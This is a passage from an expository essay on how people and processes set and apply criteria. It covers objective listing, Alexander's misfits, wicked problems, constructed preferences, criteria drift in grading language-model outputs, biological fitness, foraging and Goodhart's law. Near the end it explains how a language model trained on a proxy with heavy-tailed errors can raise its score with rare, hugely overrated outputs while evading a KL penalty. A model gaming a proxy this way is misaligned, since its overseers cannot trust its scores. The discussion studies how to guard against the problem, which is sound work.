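A simple remedy is to ask people to look again. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, had 295 business students list their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.4 on average, then received one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that those they miss are just as important.

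| Request | Objectives added on average | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list, without a warning | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any others | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any others under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Most students who weren't warned seem to have thought their lists were complete. Those who were warned found more objectives, and those given higher targets found even more, although students with a target of nine reached only about half of it. They don't appear to have padded their lists, since they rated the added objectives (7.2) about as highly as the original ones (7.3). Bond and colleagues recommend aiming to double the length of the first list.

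Examples can make a list of objectives less complete. In another experiment, students who received four sample objectives before listing their own missed an average of 10.8 relevant items on the master list, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no samples. Research on memory has similarly found that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. Bond and colleagues therefore advise group members to write their lists separately before discussing them.

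Prompting also leaves many objectives undiscovered. Twenty doctoral students listed their objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then tried again under five headings. They eventually ticked an average of about 22 objectives as relevant. Their first lists had covered 9.6 of these and the second attempt added 2.9, so they still missed more than nine.

When Bond and colleagues asked students why they had left out objectives for buying a poster, about half said they had concentrated on too few aspects of the choice, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough. A reanalysis of the 2008 data seemed to support the first explanation, though some of the gap it found would arise by chance. In one group, the students listed 2.6 objectives in their largest category, compared with the 1.8 expected if categories made no difference. But the analysis ranked each student's categories by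 the number of objectives listed in them, so the top category would tend to be above 1.8 anyway. Similarly, if four coins are tossed ten times each, the one with the most heads will usually have more than five.

### Noticing what does not fit

Prompts work for criteria that people can name without seeing a result. But the architect Christopher Alexander argued in *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964) that people judge a form (the thing a designer makes) mainly by noticing where it fails to fit its context (everything that places demands on it). Someone looking for a button to match the others on a shirt rejects one because it is too large and another because it is too dark, and stops when they find one with nothing wrong. They do this without first describing the right button in full.

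Alexander called each such failure a misfit. For example, a kettle has a misfit if its handle burns the user's hand. Anyone can state a single misfit, and each provides a yes-or-no test, like a goal. But a list of misfits has no natural end. A kettle interacts with its surroundings in countless ways, and nobody has thought of most of the ways it could fail because no kettle has failed in those ways. Designers can list only the misfits that seem likely, as Alexander did when he listed 141 requirements for a village in India.

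Noticing a misfit shows that a design fails in some respect, but the absence of noticed misfits is much weaker evidence that the design is good, since it depends on who looked and for how long. Alexander's account is also less useful for explaining merits that go beyond an absence of faults, such as why a reader may love only one of two novels after finding nothing wrong with either.

The options being considered also affect which criteria people think of. In *Ends and Means in Planning*, the political scientist Edward Banfield distinguished the active elements of an end, which a planner is trying to bring about, from the contextual elements, which the planner isn't pursuing but would be worse off without. His example is a man who burned down his house to get the rats out of the cellar. People with rats don't list "keep the house" among their aims, because the usual ways of killing rats don't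 threaten it. The criterion becomes relevant only when someone considers an option that would violate it. A city choosing among three ordinary playgrounds can therefore leave many more criteria unstated than a city open to any design.

Designers can correct misfits one at a time without a complete list, but this works well only if one correction doesn't undo another. Alexander illustrated the point with 100 lights, each of which represents a misfit when it is on. Every second, a light that is on has an even chance of going off. A light that is off has an even chance of coming back on, provided that some light connected to it is on. The time until all the lights are off depends on the connections:

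- If there are none, it takes about eight seconds on average.
- If the lights form ten separate groups of ten, each group takes about 17 minutes.
- If every light is connected to every other, it takes about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or 4 × 10²² years.

Alexander thought that traditional builders achieved good fit gradually, by changing little at a time and repairing faults as they appeared, so a sound type of house could develop without anyone stating what made it sound.

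### Problems with no stopping rule

The design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber were more pessimistic. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they described most public policy problems as "wicked" and listed ten properties of such problems, one of which is that they have no stopping rule. Someone working on a chess problem knows when they have solved it. A planner who wants to reduce poverty must first decide what the problem is, and that depends on which solutions the planner has in mind. If poverty is due to a lack of skills, the planner must study schools, and if it is due to ill health, the planner must study clinics. There is always another cause to examine, so more work might always improve the plan. Rittel and Webber thought that planners stop and call a plan "good enough" because they run out of time, money or patience.

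In Simon's example of satisficing, a house seller sets a price in advance and stops when an offer meets it. Rittel and Webber's planner seems to satisfice too, but stops for some other reason and calls the result good enough afterwards.

Simon published an answer to this kind of pessimism in the same year, though not as a reply to Rittel and Webber. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) describes an architect who starts designing a house with no definite test of a good house and no definite set of possible houses. The architect settles the general arrangement, then works on parts such as the structure and the heating one at a time. Each part is a fairly well-structured problem with its own tests. Work on one part also brings further requirements to mind. Drawing the bedrooms, for example, might remind the architect to ask about street noise. Simon recognised that someone working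 this way may overlook how the parts affect one another.

This explains how a person can begin without a complete standard, but it doesn't supply one for judging the finished house. An architect who has solved every part can check the design only against the requirements that came to mind. Rittel and Webber's point about stopping therefore still applies to the design as a whole. Their point is less convincing when people agree on what counts as success, as with keeping a town dry.

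Rittel and Webber also observed that a city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then easily correct it. This limits Alexander's gradual method, which depends on repairing each misfit after it appears. An architect can redraw a bedroom without much trouble, but by the time residents discover what is wrong with a motorway, the houses in its path have already been demolished.

### Tastes that form with experience

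All these difficulties could arise even if people's values never changed. Simon's remark that an organism has to eat cheese to know how well it likes it raises the possibility that experience also changes the pay-offs. He added that someone may choose an option partly to learn about their own pay-off function, so the information is part of what they gain.

Suppose a shopper values their usual cheese at 6 a week. They think a new one is equally likely to be worth 9 or 2, so its average value is 5.5. For a single week, they should buy the usual cheese. Over ten weeks, the usual cheese is worth 60. If they try the new one first and then buy whichever they prefer, they can expect 5.5 in the first week and an average of 7.5 in each of the other nine, for a total of 73.

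This calculation assumes that the shopper has a fixed liking for the new cheese and only needs to discover it, but some tastes are acquired. If the shopper values the cheese at 2 on the first tasting and 9 after the tenth, the first value was accurate and the shopper's taste then changed. A shopper who gave up after one week would not have learned how much they could come to like the cheese.

The organisation theorist James March argued in 1978 that every choice rests on two guesses, one about its consequences and one about how the chooser will value them when they come. He pointed out that people know their actions will affect their later tastes, and sometimes act to change them, as when someone goes to concerts hoping to learn to like opera. Such a person can't choose by their present tastes alone. In an earlier essay, March suggested treating goals as hypotheses that people can test by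 acting on them for a time.

Other research suggests that people form some preferences while answering the question. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1;
- a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

Two bets, one safer than the other, are worth almost the same on average, at $3.95 and $3.94. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people did this every time they chose the safer bet. Either answer alone could be taken as the person's true preference, but the two contradict each other. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that they focus on different features of the bets when choosing than when pricing.

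In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 students whether they would buy various goods for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Although an arbitrary number affected their prices, the students still compared goods sensibly, with more than 95 per cent valuing the keyboard above a trackball. When Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis ran similar experiments in 2012, the arbitrary numbers had much weaker effects, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

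Simon eventually treated changing aims as a normal part of design. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he argued for designing without final goals and compared the process to painting in oils, where each patch of paint changes the pattern on the canvas and gives the painter new ideas. He made the same point about the rebuilding of central Pittsburgh. Architects disagreed about the merits of the original plans, but Simon thought the plans' main effect was to show that an attractive city centre was possible. This led to further building and changed residents' attitudes. In his view, planners who set "final" goals are really choosing their successors' starting conditions, which is one reason to leave those successors with options.

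A plan without final goals still needs standards for judging the next step. A painter can see that a colour is wrong without knowing what the finished picture will look like. Simon's proposal therefore still requires a standard at each step, though not a permanent one.

### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched developers revise their criteria while judging examples of text generated by large language models. Developers who use these models may have to check thousands of outputs, so they automate the work with small tests. Each test checks whether an output meets one criterion, such as being concise.

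Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool to help developers create these tests. A language model suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and then writes several candidate tests for each. Meanwhile, the developer grades a sample of outputs as good or bad. EvalGen selects the tests that best match the grades by failing most of the bad outputs and few of the good ones.

Nine professional developers tried EvalGen on a task adapted from real use. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them define the criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Even developers who started by grading refined their criteria as they graded more outputs. Some went back and changed earlier grades. Certain criteria also seemed to depend on which outputs a developer had seen.

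Drift changes the grades used to check a test as well as the written criteria. Suppose a developer grades ten outputs, marks two of them bad, and obtains a test that fails exactly those two, so the test agrees perfectly with the grades. The developer then notices that some outputs sound rude, decides that this matters, and changes three grades from good to bad. The same test now catches only two of five bad outputs. Neither the test nor the outputs have changed, so the earlier agreement applied only to the standard the developer held at the time.

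Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't completely settle the criteria before they judge outputs. A study of nine people and one task can't establish such a general claim, and EvalGen encouraged the developers to move back and forth between criteria and grades. But the result fits Alexander's account, since an output can reveal a fault that nobody thought to rule out.

### Finding a criterion or making one

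A developer who starts marking down rude outputs may always have disliked rudeness but never had reason to mention it. Or they may have had no view about tone until they had to grade such outputs. In the first case they already had the criterion but had not put it into words, and in the second they partly created it by choosing how to grade. Their written criteria, both before and after the grading, would look the same in either case.

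Psychologists have had similar trouble showing that choices change preferences. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, choose between two of them, and then rate all the products again. The chosen product usually rose in their ratings and the rejected one fell. For decades, researchers took this as evidence that choosing had changed the women's preferences.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the same pattern can appear when preferences stay fixed. Suppose someone's true values for two products are 7 and 5, but small random errors lead them to rate both at 6. They then choose the one worth 7. If their second ratings are accurate, the chosen product rises to 7 and the other falls to 5, although their preferences haven't changed. The choice reflected a difference in preference that was absent from the first ratings.

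Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan avoided this problem in an experiment published the same year. They flashed meaningless strings of characters and told volunteers that these were the names of two holiday destinations, shown too briefly to read. The volunteers picked one, then learned which destination they had supposedly chosen. They later rated that destination more highly than before, but ratings did not rise when a computer had made the choice. The volunteers' preferences could not have guided a choice between meaningless strings, so the choice must have affected the ratings. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, also found an effect of choice on preferences across studies designed to exclude Chen and Risen's explanation.

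These experiments show that choosing can change how much someone likes an option, but not that it creates a new criterion, such as politeness. Neither Bond's students nor Shankar's developers took part in a test that could distinguish forming criteria from discovering them. Such a test could give two groups of graders the same outputs in different orders. If the graders were only discovering criteria they already had, the groups should end up with similar criteria once both had seen all the outputs. A lasting difference would suggest that the order had helped to form the criteria, although it could also arise because people remember early examples better.

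The right remedy depends on why the standards are hard to list. When a criterion exists but nobody has stated it, prompts can draw it out if people are able to name it, and paired comparisons can reveal it if they recognise it only on sight. Plan B for the playground beat plan C on both upkeep and play. If the official looks at both drawings and still prefers C, either the official has made a mistake or the list lacks a criterion. Asking what is wrong with B may reveal that it would send traffic past children walking to school. The psychologist George Kelly devised a related method in the 1950s. He asked people how two of three cases were alike and different from the third, which produced criteria in their own words.

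Comparisons are less useful when people form their criteria while answering. Their answers may then depend on which pairs they saw first, and exact weights calculated from those answers will give a false impression of precision. In that case, it is better to adopt a provisional standard, try it on a few cases, revise it, and judge the earlier cases again. This takes more work and is practical only if people can still undo the early decisions. There is also a risk that people will adjust the standard to approve whatever they have already produced.

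Keeping a record of the old standard can help developers tell whether they have filled a gap in their list or changed their standard. When they mark down outputs for rudeness, they can ask whether they would have accepted that criterion on the first day if someone had pointed it out. If so, they have probably filled a gap and should apply the criterion to every earlier output. If not, their standard has changed, and they have to decide which version should apply to the work they have already approved.

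## Fitness in biology and the problem of naming what is maximised

Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and immune systems without anyone stating a criterion, whereas the developers who graded text always had criteria, even though they kept revising them. Organisms differ, some leave more descendants than others, and offspring tend to resemble their parents, so the features of the successful ones become more common. Biologists call this kind of success fitness. If biologists could define fitness exactly and show that selection maximises it, evolution would be an optimiser whose criterion people worked out afterwards.

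### Averages that mislead

The obvious measure of fitness is the expected number of offspring. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely and affect every plant in a field alike. Plants of type A multiply by 3 in a good year and by 0.5 in a bad one, while plants of type B always multiply by 1.4. A third type, C, hedges. Half of its seeds grow into plants like A and half into plants like B, whichever kind the parent was.

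| Type | Good year | Bad year | Average | Geometric mean | Growth after ten good and ten bad years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.22 | 58-fold |
| B | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 837-fold |
| C | 2.2 | 0.95 | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1,590-fold |

A has the highest average but grows least. The geometric mean predicts the order correctly because growth compounds from year to year. One good year and one bad year together multiply A by 1.5, the same as growing by a factor of about 1.22 each year.

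The ordinary average is correct. Over 20 years, the expected size of A's population is about 72,600 times its starting size, because a few histories with many good years produce enormous populations. But A outgrows B only if at least 12 of the 20 years are good, which has a chance of about 25 per cent. Over 100 years, A's chance of outgrowing B falls to about 7 per cent.

The answer also depends on whether all the plants have their good and bad years at the same time. If each year half of the A plants have a good year and half a bad one, the A population multiplies by 1.75 and easily outgrows B. Each plant faces the same odds as before, so those odds alone are not enough to tell which type is fitter.

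### Growth in a crowd

Growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, type B would be about 400 trillion times as numerous after a century. Real populations run out of food or space first. Any population that persists without a lasting rise or fall has a long-run growth rate of zero, whatever its features, so long-run growth can't distinguish one established population from another.

Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992), in *How Should We Define ‘Fitness’ for General Ecological Scenarios?*, proposed measuring the growth of a rare newcomer instead. If N(t) is the number of newcomers at time t, their fitness is the value that

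(ln N(T) − ln N(0)) / T

approaches as T becomes very large, while they remain too rare to affect the conditions that the residents create. Biologists call this invasion fitness. A newcomer with positive invasion fitness can spread if it survives the early risk of dying out by chance, and one with negative invasion fitness disappears. In an empty field, the formula gives the logarithm of the geometric mean, about 0.20 for A and 0.34 for B.

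Suppose a single food limits the residents, and their births equal their deaths when there are 10 units of it per square metre. A mutant whose births equal its deaths at 8 units will increase, eat the food down to 8 and starve the residents out. It can do this even if it multiplies more slowly than they do when food is plentiful.

Successful invasions can also leave a population worse off. Suppose each tree in a forest of short trees produces 100 seeds. A single tall tree takes its neighbours' light and produces 120, so tall trees spread. Once all the trees are tall, each uses so much energy growing its trunk that it produces only 80 seeds. A short tree in their shade would produce 40, so short trees can't spread again.

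The tall type is then an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning no alternative can invade it. It maximises invasion fitness, since its own is zero and every alternative's is negative, but only under the conditions it creates. The number of seeds per tree fell as the population evolved towards this strategy. Metz and colleagues therefore hold that there is "no general sense" in which evolution maximises fitness. They add that a population may never reach a stable strategy even when one exists, and that at some points a population evolves towards the point and then splits into two types.

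The variants in a population may have no overall fitness ranking. In 1996, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described a Californian lizard with three kinds of male. Aggressive males take territory from those that guard their mates, sneaky males steal matings from aggressive ones, and guarding males keep the sneaky ones away, so whichever kind is common, another can spread.

Invasion fitness applies only under certain conditions. Metz and colleagues assume that the environment has no lasting trend, since otherwise there is no long-run rate to calculate. They also assume that one mutant has nearly replaced its predecessor before the next useful one appears. Metz (2006), in *Fitness*, lists clonal reproduction, in which offspring are copies of one parent, among the conditions for a general definition. Benton and Grant, in *Evolutionary fitness in ecology*, note that each common measure of fitness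 rests on different assumptions and suits only some circumstances.

### Genes that work only in combination

Sexual reproduction causes further trouble because it breaks up combinations of genes. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists three results that the statistician Patrick Moran had proved in 1964 for a standard model of two genes:

- the frequencies of the versions of each gene do not determine a population's average fitness;
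- a population can come to rest at a point that is not a maximum, or any other level point, of average fitness;
- average fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

A simplified example shows all three. Each organism carries one copy of each of two genes. The first gene has versions P and p, and the second has Q and q. PQ and pq organisms always survive to breed, while Pq and pQ organisms do so half the time.

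Suppose the population starts as half PQ and half pq, so average fitness is 1. Half of all matings pair a PQ with a pq, and if the two genes are inherited independently, half of their offspring are mixed. A quarter of the next generation is therefore mixed, and average fitness falls to 0.875. Selection removes half of the mixed organisms, but mating produces more. Average fitness falls to about 0.84 in the following generation and levels off at about 0.82, even though P, p, Q and q each stay at a frequency of one half.

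That resting point is unstable, because if PQ became slightly more common than pq, it would eventually take over and average fitness would return to 1. In Moran's model, however, even stable resting points need not be maxima. The interaction is the same kind as the one between the sandpit and the pump, but a hill-climber on an NK landscape keeps a good combination once it finds one.

### Fitness as a tendency

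Defining fitness as the number of offspring an organism actually has would let biologists avoid choosing a formula, but it would also make "the fittest leave the most offspring" true by definition, so the claim would explain nothing. The definition would also mean that if lightning killed one of two identical twins before it bred, and the other went on to have offspring, the survivor was fitter.

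In the late 1970s, the philosophers Robert Brandon, Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed that fitness is a propensity, a tendency to leave offspring in a given environment. An organism can be fit without ever breeding, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. This removes the circularity of defining fitness as reproductive success and then using it to explain that success, because a tendency can explain a result without guaranteeing it.

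It is hard to say how strong the tendency is. The expected number of offspring fails as a measure for the plants, and it can also fail when every year is the same. In a population with three daughters for every son, the average son has three times as many children as the average daughter, because every child has one father and one mother. A mother of ten sons therefore has as many offspring as a mother of ten daughters but can expect three times as many grandchildren.

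Fitness can also depend on population size. The geneticist John Gillespie showed in 1974 that, in a population of constant size N, chance variation between individuals lowers fitness by roughly the variance in offspring number divided by N. An organism that leaves either no offspring or two, with equal probability, has a fitness of about 0.9 in a population of 10 and 0.999 in a population of 1,000, relative to an organism that always leaves one.

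Brandon later accepted that the expected number of offspring needs a correction whose form varies from case to case. Another reply is to identify fitness with the full probability distribution of offspring numbers. This is accurate, but it provides no rule for deciding which of two distributions is better. The propensity interpretation therefore explains what kind of thing fitness is without supplying an evaluation function.

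### Organisms as maximisers

Biologists who study behaviour nevertheless ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise its fitness, and often predict its behaviour well. The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify this practice with his Formal Darwinism Project. In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, Grafen (2008) describes the project's aim as a formal argument linking population genetics to the optimisation of fitness, which must also define fitness.

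Grafen treats each organism as if it faced an optimisation problem, then proves links between the solution to that problem and changes in gene frequencies. For example, if every organism is doing the best it can, selection does not change gene frequencies and would not favour any other permitted option that appeared. If organisms differ in how well they do, genes associated with doing better become more common. When the links hold, a biologist can describe an organism as a maximiser without supposing that it calculates anything.

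In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha found that the project does not cover cases in which success depends on what others do, such as the forest, or deal satisfactorily with genetic constraints that make fitness fall, as in Moran's model. He still thinks talk of agents is reasonable to the extent that an organism's features have evolved to serve one overall goal. This unity can break down, as it does in house mice. A male with one copy of a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype passes it to about 90 per cent of his offspring instead of half, although males with two copies die before birth or are sterile.

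Some biologists have looked for support in the geneticist R. A. Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection. On the modern reading, the theorem is exactly true but covers only the part of the change in average fitness that comes from changes in gene frequencies while each gene's average effect stays constant. In the example with P and Q, that part is zero in every generation, even as average fitness falls. Grafen defends the theorem's central place in evolutionary biology. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *Natural Selection and the Maximization of Fitness* that neither the theorem nor Formal Darwinism establishes a biologically significant principle of maximisation.

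Part of the disagreement comes from treating different claims as one. Birch (2017), in *Fitness Maximization*, distinguishes four principles, none of which entails any of the others. Each concerns either a population's average fitness or the strategies of individuals, and describes either where evolution stops or which way it moves. Moran's result refutes the claim that average fitness always rises, but individuals might still end up with strategies that none of them could improve on. Metz and colleagues cite proofs that, for many complicated genetic systems, the usual stable strategies are also the final stopping points of evolution.

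A final stop is only the best of the options that mutation has supplied. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this point in 1987, as Callebaut (2007) recounts in *Herbert Simon’s Silent Revolution*. Lewontin thought that a claim of optimality must leave out much historical accident to have any content, but is false if it leaves out all of it. Callebaut also describes Simon's view that organisms may escape competition by occupying new niches, and that each new species creates more niches for others. The set of options then grows as evolution proceeds.

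Birch recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether a particular trait evolved under those conditions. This seems the right response to the evidence. It lets a biologist treat a bird's clutch size as the solution to an optimisation problem without claiming that all of evolution solves one.

### Several needs and no utility function

It is much easier to say what an organism needs than to define its fitness. A squirrel has to eat, drink and avoid hawks, and an observer can check each of these without knowing whether to measure fitness by counting its children or its grandchildren. These needs are an observer's descriptions, but people who define fitness differently can still agree on them.

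In 1955 Simon promised to follow his account of the chooser with one of the environment. His autobiography, *Models of my life*, describes the sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), as a model of how an organism could meet many needs at a satisfactory level and survive. In the model, an organism lives in a kind of maze with food at a few scattered points. It wanders until it sees food, goes to it by the shortest path, eats and rests.

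Four quantities determine its chance of survival: the proportion p of points that have food, the number d of paths leading on from each point, the number v of moves ahead that it can see, and the number H of moves it can make between meals. Each move brings dᵛ new points into view. The organism must see food while it still has v moves left, so it has H − v moves in which to search. The probability that it starves before its next meal is therefore

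(1 − p)^((H − v)dᵛ).

Suppose one point in 1,000 has food, four paths lead on from each point, and the organism sees three moves ahead and can search for 100 moves before starving. Each move reveals 64 new points, and the organism starves about once in 600 searches. The risk would fall to about one in 370,000 if it could search for 200 moves, or to about one in 100 billion if it could instead see one move further. The organism survives because its eyesight and energy stores suit the way food is spread through its environment, without solving any optimisation problem. Miłkowski stresses this dependence on the environment in *Models of Environment*, and notes that Simon compared his organism with the simple robots Grey Walter had built.

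Adding further needs doesn't require a common scale for comparing them. Suppose the organism can go 15 more moves without water and 60 without food, and sees water ten moves away in one direction and food five moves away in the other. If it eats first, it needs 20 moves to reach the water and dies of thirst on the way. If it drinks first, it reaches the food after 25 moves, well before it would starve. The deadlines determine the order, so the organism doesn't have to decide how much water a given amount of food is worth. If it could go only 20 moves without food, it would die whichever it did first, with or without a utility function.

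The model works because each need has a limit beyond which more is of no use, and because the environment usually leaves time to meet them all. If the best food is near a predator, the organism faces a trade-off again, because it must accept a higher risk of being eaten to reduce its risk of starving. Survival is also only a minimum standard, since an organism that meets all its needs may still lose out to one that does so and raises more young.

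### Whether foragers optimise or satisfice

Biologists have argued about Simon's conclusion mainly in studies of how animals look for food. In 1992, the ecologist David Ward proposed satisficing as an alternative to optimal foraging theory. Nonacs and Dill (1993) replied in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?* that if satisficing means doing enough to survive and reproduce, it is untestable because every living species does it. If it means using a quick rule because time is short, they argued, it is a kind of optimising, because the best quick rule is the optimum under that constraint. They added that animals with a better rule would soon outcompete those with a poor one.

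Ward had cited Nonacs and Dill's research on ants. Colonies fed a full-strength diet had no statistically significant growth advantage over colonies fed the same diet at half strength, so Ward suggested that a satisficing colony would be indifferent between the two. Nonacs and Dill pointed out that the colonies consistently preferred the more concentrated food. When the richer food was also more dangerous, the difference in calories hardly predicted which patch the ants used, but the difference in expected colony growth accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation in their choice.

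This is good evidence that the ants did more than meet a minimum. It also shows how hard it is to name what a forager maximises, since Nonacs and Dill had to reject energy and worker safety before settling on colony growth. They admit that the broadest claim, that a perfectly adapted organism leaves the most offspring possible, is a definition, not a prediction. Callebaut objects that such a definition makes optimality impossible to test.

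Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, responded to the criticism that satisficing makes no predictions. They compared robust satisficing with the marginal value theorem, a standard model in which an animal leaves a patch of food when it would gain more by moving on, after accounting for travel. Suppose an animal has 100 minutes left to feed. It expects 10 joules a minute where it is and 12 in the next patch, and moving uses 100 joules. Its expected gain is 1,000 joules if it stays and 1,100 if it moves, so the theorem predicts that it will move.

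A robust satisficer asks how far both estimates could fall short before it failed to get what it needs:

| Joules needed | Error tolerated by staying | Error tolerated by moving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 70% | 67% | Stay |
| 800 | 20% | 25% | Move |

The choice changes at 500 joules. An animal that needs little should therefore stay in a poor patch for longer than the theorem predicts. Carmel and Ben-Haim reviewed 26 studies of species including bumblebees, sunfish, pigeons and bats. In 19 studies the animals stayed longer than the theorem predicts, in four their behaviour matched the prediction, and in three it fitted neither model.

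The count is strong evidence against the simple theorem but much weaker evidence for satisficing. Carmel and Ben-Haim could not measure how much any animal needed. They inferred that needs were low because no animals died, but in some experiments the animals weighed only 80 to 90 per cent of their original weight and were presumably hungry. They also counted a study of great tits in favour of their model, although the birds matched the theorem in five experiments and stayed too long in seven.

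Other explanations predict long stays too. In a good environment, an animal that leaves patches at random will stay longer on average than the optimum. Animals may also stay to learn. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (2025) describes strategies that seek knowledge of the environment and gain food only indirectly, and reports that biologists still disagree about whether animals maximise reward at all.

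A better test would keep the patches the same and vary how much energy the animal needs. In the example, a robust satisficer would stay when it needed 300 joules and move when it needed 800, while an animal that maximised energy would move in both cases. Even after a clear result, people could still argue about whether to call the animal a satisficer or an optimiser, because Carmel and Ben-Haim concede that their forager optimises a trade-off between energy and robustness.

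### What carries over to designed systems

The arithmetic of growth applies to anything that compounds. A firm that stakes its whole reserve each year on ventures that all triple or all halve together is in type A's position, and the average return is a poor predictor of its long-run wealth. Spreading the reserve over independent ventures reduces the risk and also makes the average return a better guide. As in the forest, success can also depend on what competitors do. A trading program that makes money when few firms use it may lose money once others copy it, and testing the program on its own would not reveal this.

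Like Simon's organism, a machine with adequate stores may be able to meet several requirements in order of urgency without a rate of exchange between them. Engineers can also use foraging theory directly. *Generalizing foraging theory for analysis and design* extends it to machines that choose which tasks to process, and includes designs that minimise the chance of missing a performance target.

Evolutionary algorithms in computer science repeatedly vary and select candidate solutions. Gabor (2021) observes in *Self-Adaptive Fitness in Evolutionary Processes* that a designer usually sets the algorithm's goal in advance, as a fitness function. In nature, by contrast, biologists can mostly judge fitness only afterwards, by seeing which genes have spread. Gabor also reports that an algorithm sometimes does better on the designer's goal when it selects by a different function, such as one that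 also rewards variety among the candidates. Even then, the result is better only by the designer's standard.

If a biologist chooses the wrong measure of fitness, the predictions fail, but the organisms don't change. The trees' decline from 100 seeds to 80 is not a malfunction, because nobody intended them to produce as many seeds as possible. An engineer's system, however, may score perfectly on the wrong measure and still do something that nobody wanted.

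Animal breeders, like engineers, have to choose what to maximise. A breeder who wants more eggs from each cage might select the hens that lay the most, but some of those hens may do well by injuring their cage-mates. In 1996, the geneticist William Muir reported that when hens were selected by the performance of the whole cage instead, annual mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to about 9 per cent in the fourth.

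## How hard to optimise a criterion known to be incomplete

A hen's own egg count was a proxy for what the breeder wanted, but it left out her effect on her cage-mates. People often know that a criterion is incomplete in this way but can't write down what is missing. One possible response is to accept a good score instead of insisting on the highest. Like Ben-Haim's robust satisficing, this is satisficing for safety, but it guards against a flaw in the standard rather than in the predicted results.

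Whether a proxy fails as a target depends on how its errors are distributed and what causes them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the familiar warning that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Taken literally, this overstates the problem, because it would make every incomplete criterion useless as a target.

### Errors unrelated to quality

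Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero and equal variance. An option that scores s has an expected true value of s/2, because on average half of the score is error. If the error had nine times the variance of the true value, the expected true value would be s/10. In both cases a higher score predicts a higher true value, so the chooser should take the option with the highest score.

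If both variances are 1, the top scorer among 10 options has an average score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. Among 1,000 options, its average score is 4.6 and its average true value is 2.3. The top scorer's true value is lower on average than its score, but selecting from more options still increases it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which a proxy overrates every option by the same amount and so ranks them correctly. An incomplete criterion is therefore not in itself a reason to satisfice.

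### Rare but very large errors

The result changes if a few errors are enormous. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is exact for 99 options in 100, but overrates the other one by somewhere between 10 and 1,000 points, whatever its true value. Someone who picks at random from the options above a threshold can expect these results:

| Threshold | Overrated share of the options that pass | Average true value |
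|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 6% | 1.43 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.64 |
| 3 | 88% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.01 |

Raising the threshold removes poor options at first, but above about 2 it mostly removes good options that the proxy has scored correctly. An optimiser choosing among 1,000 options almost certainly takes an overrated one, and does no better on average than someone who ignores the scores. A satisficer with a threshold of 2 does much better, but one with a threshold of 4 does as badly as the optimiser.

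Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises without limit, the average true value of the options that pass falls back to the average for all options. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the options that pass rises without limit. They note that picking at random above a threshold could represent a satisficing agent, so satisficing with a very high standard gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors.

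Developers who train a language model to score well on a proxy often add a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities depart from the original model's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can add a point to its average proxy score by producing an output overrated by 1,000 points once in every 1,000 attempts. It otherwise behaves as before, so the penalty is small and its true performance hardly changes.

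Limiting the score that any one output can receive prevents this. The limit works like an aspiration level, because the model gains nothing by exceeding it. Limiting only the average score is not enough because a few enormous errors can still produce the required average.

Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available evaluators of language-model outputs and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of true value. If the same resources can improve either the score or the true result, using them for one may reduce the other.

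### Criteria that lose out

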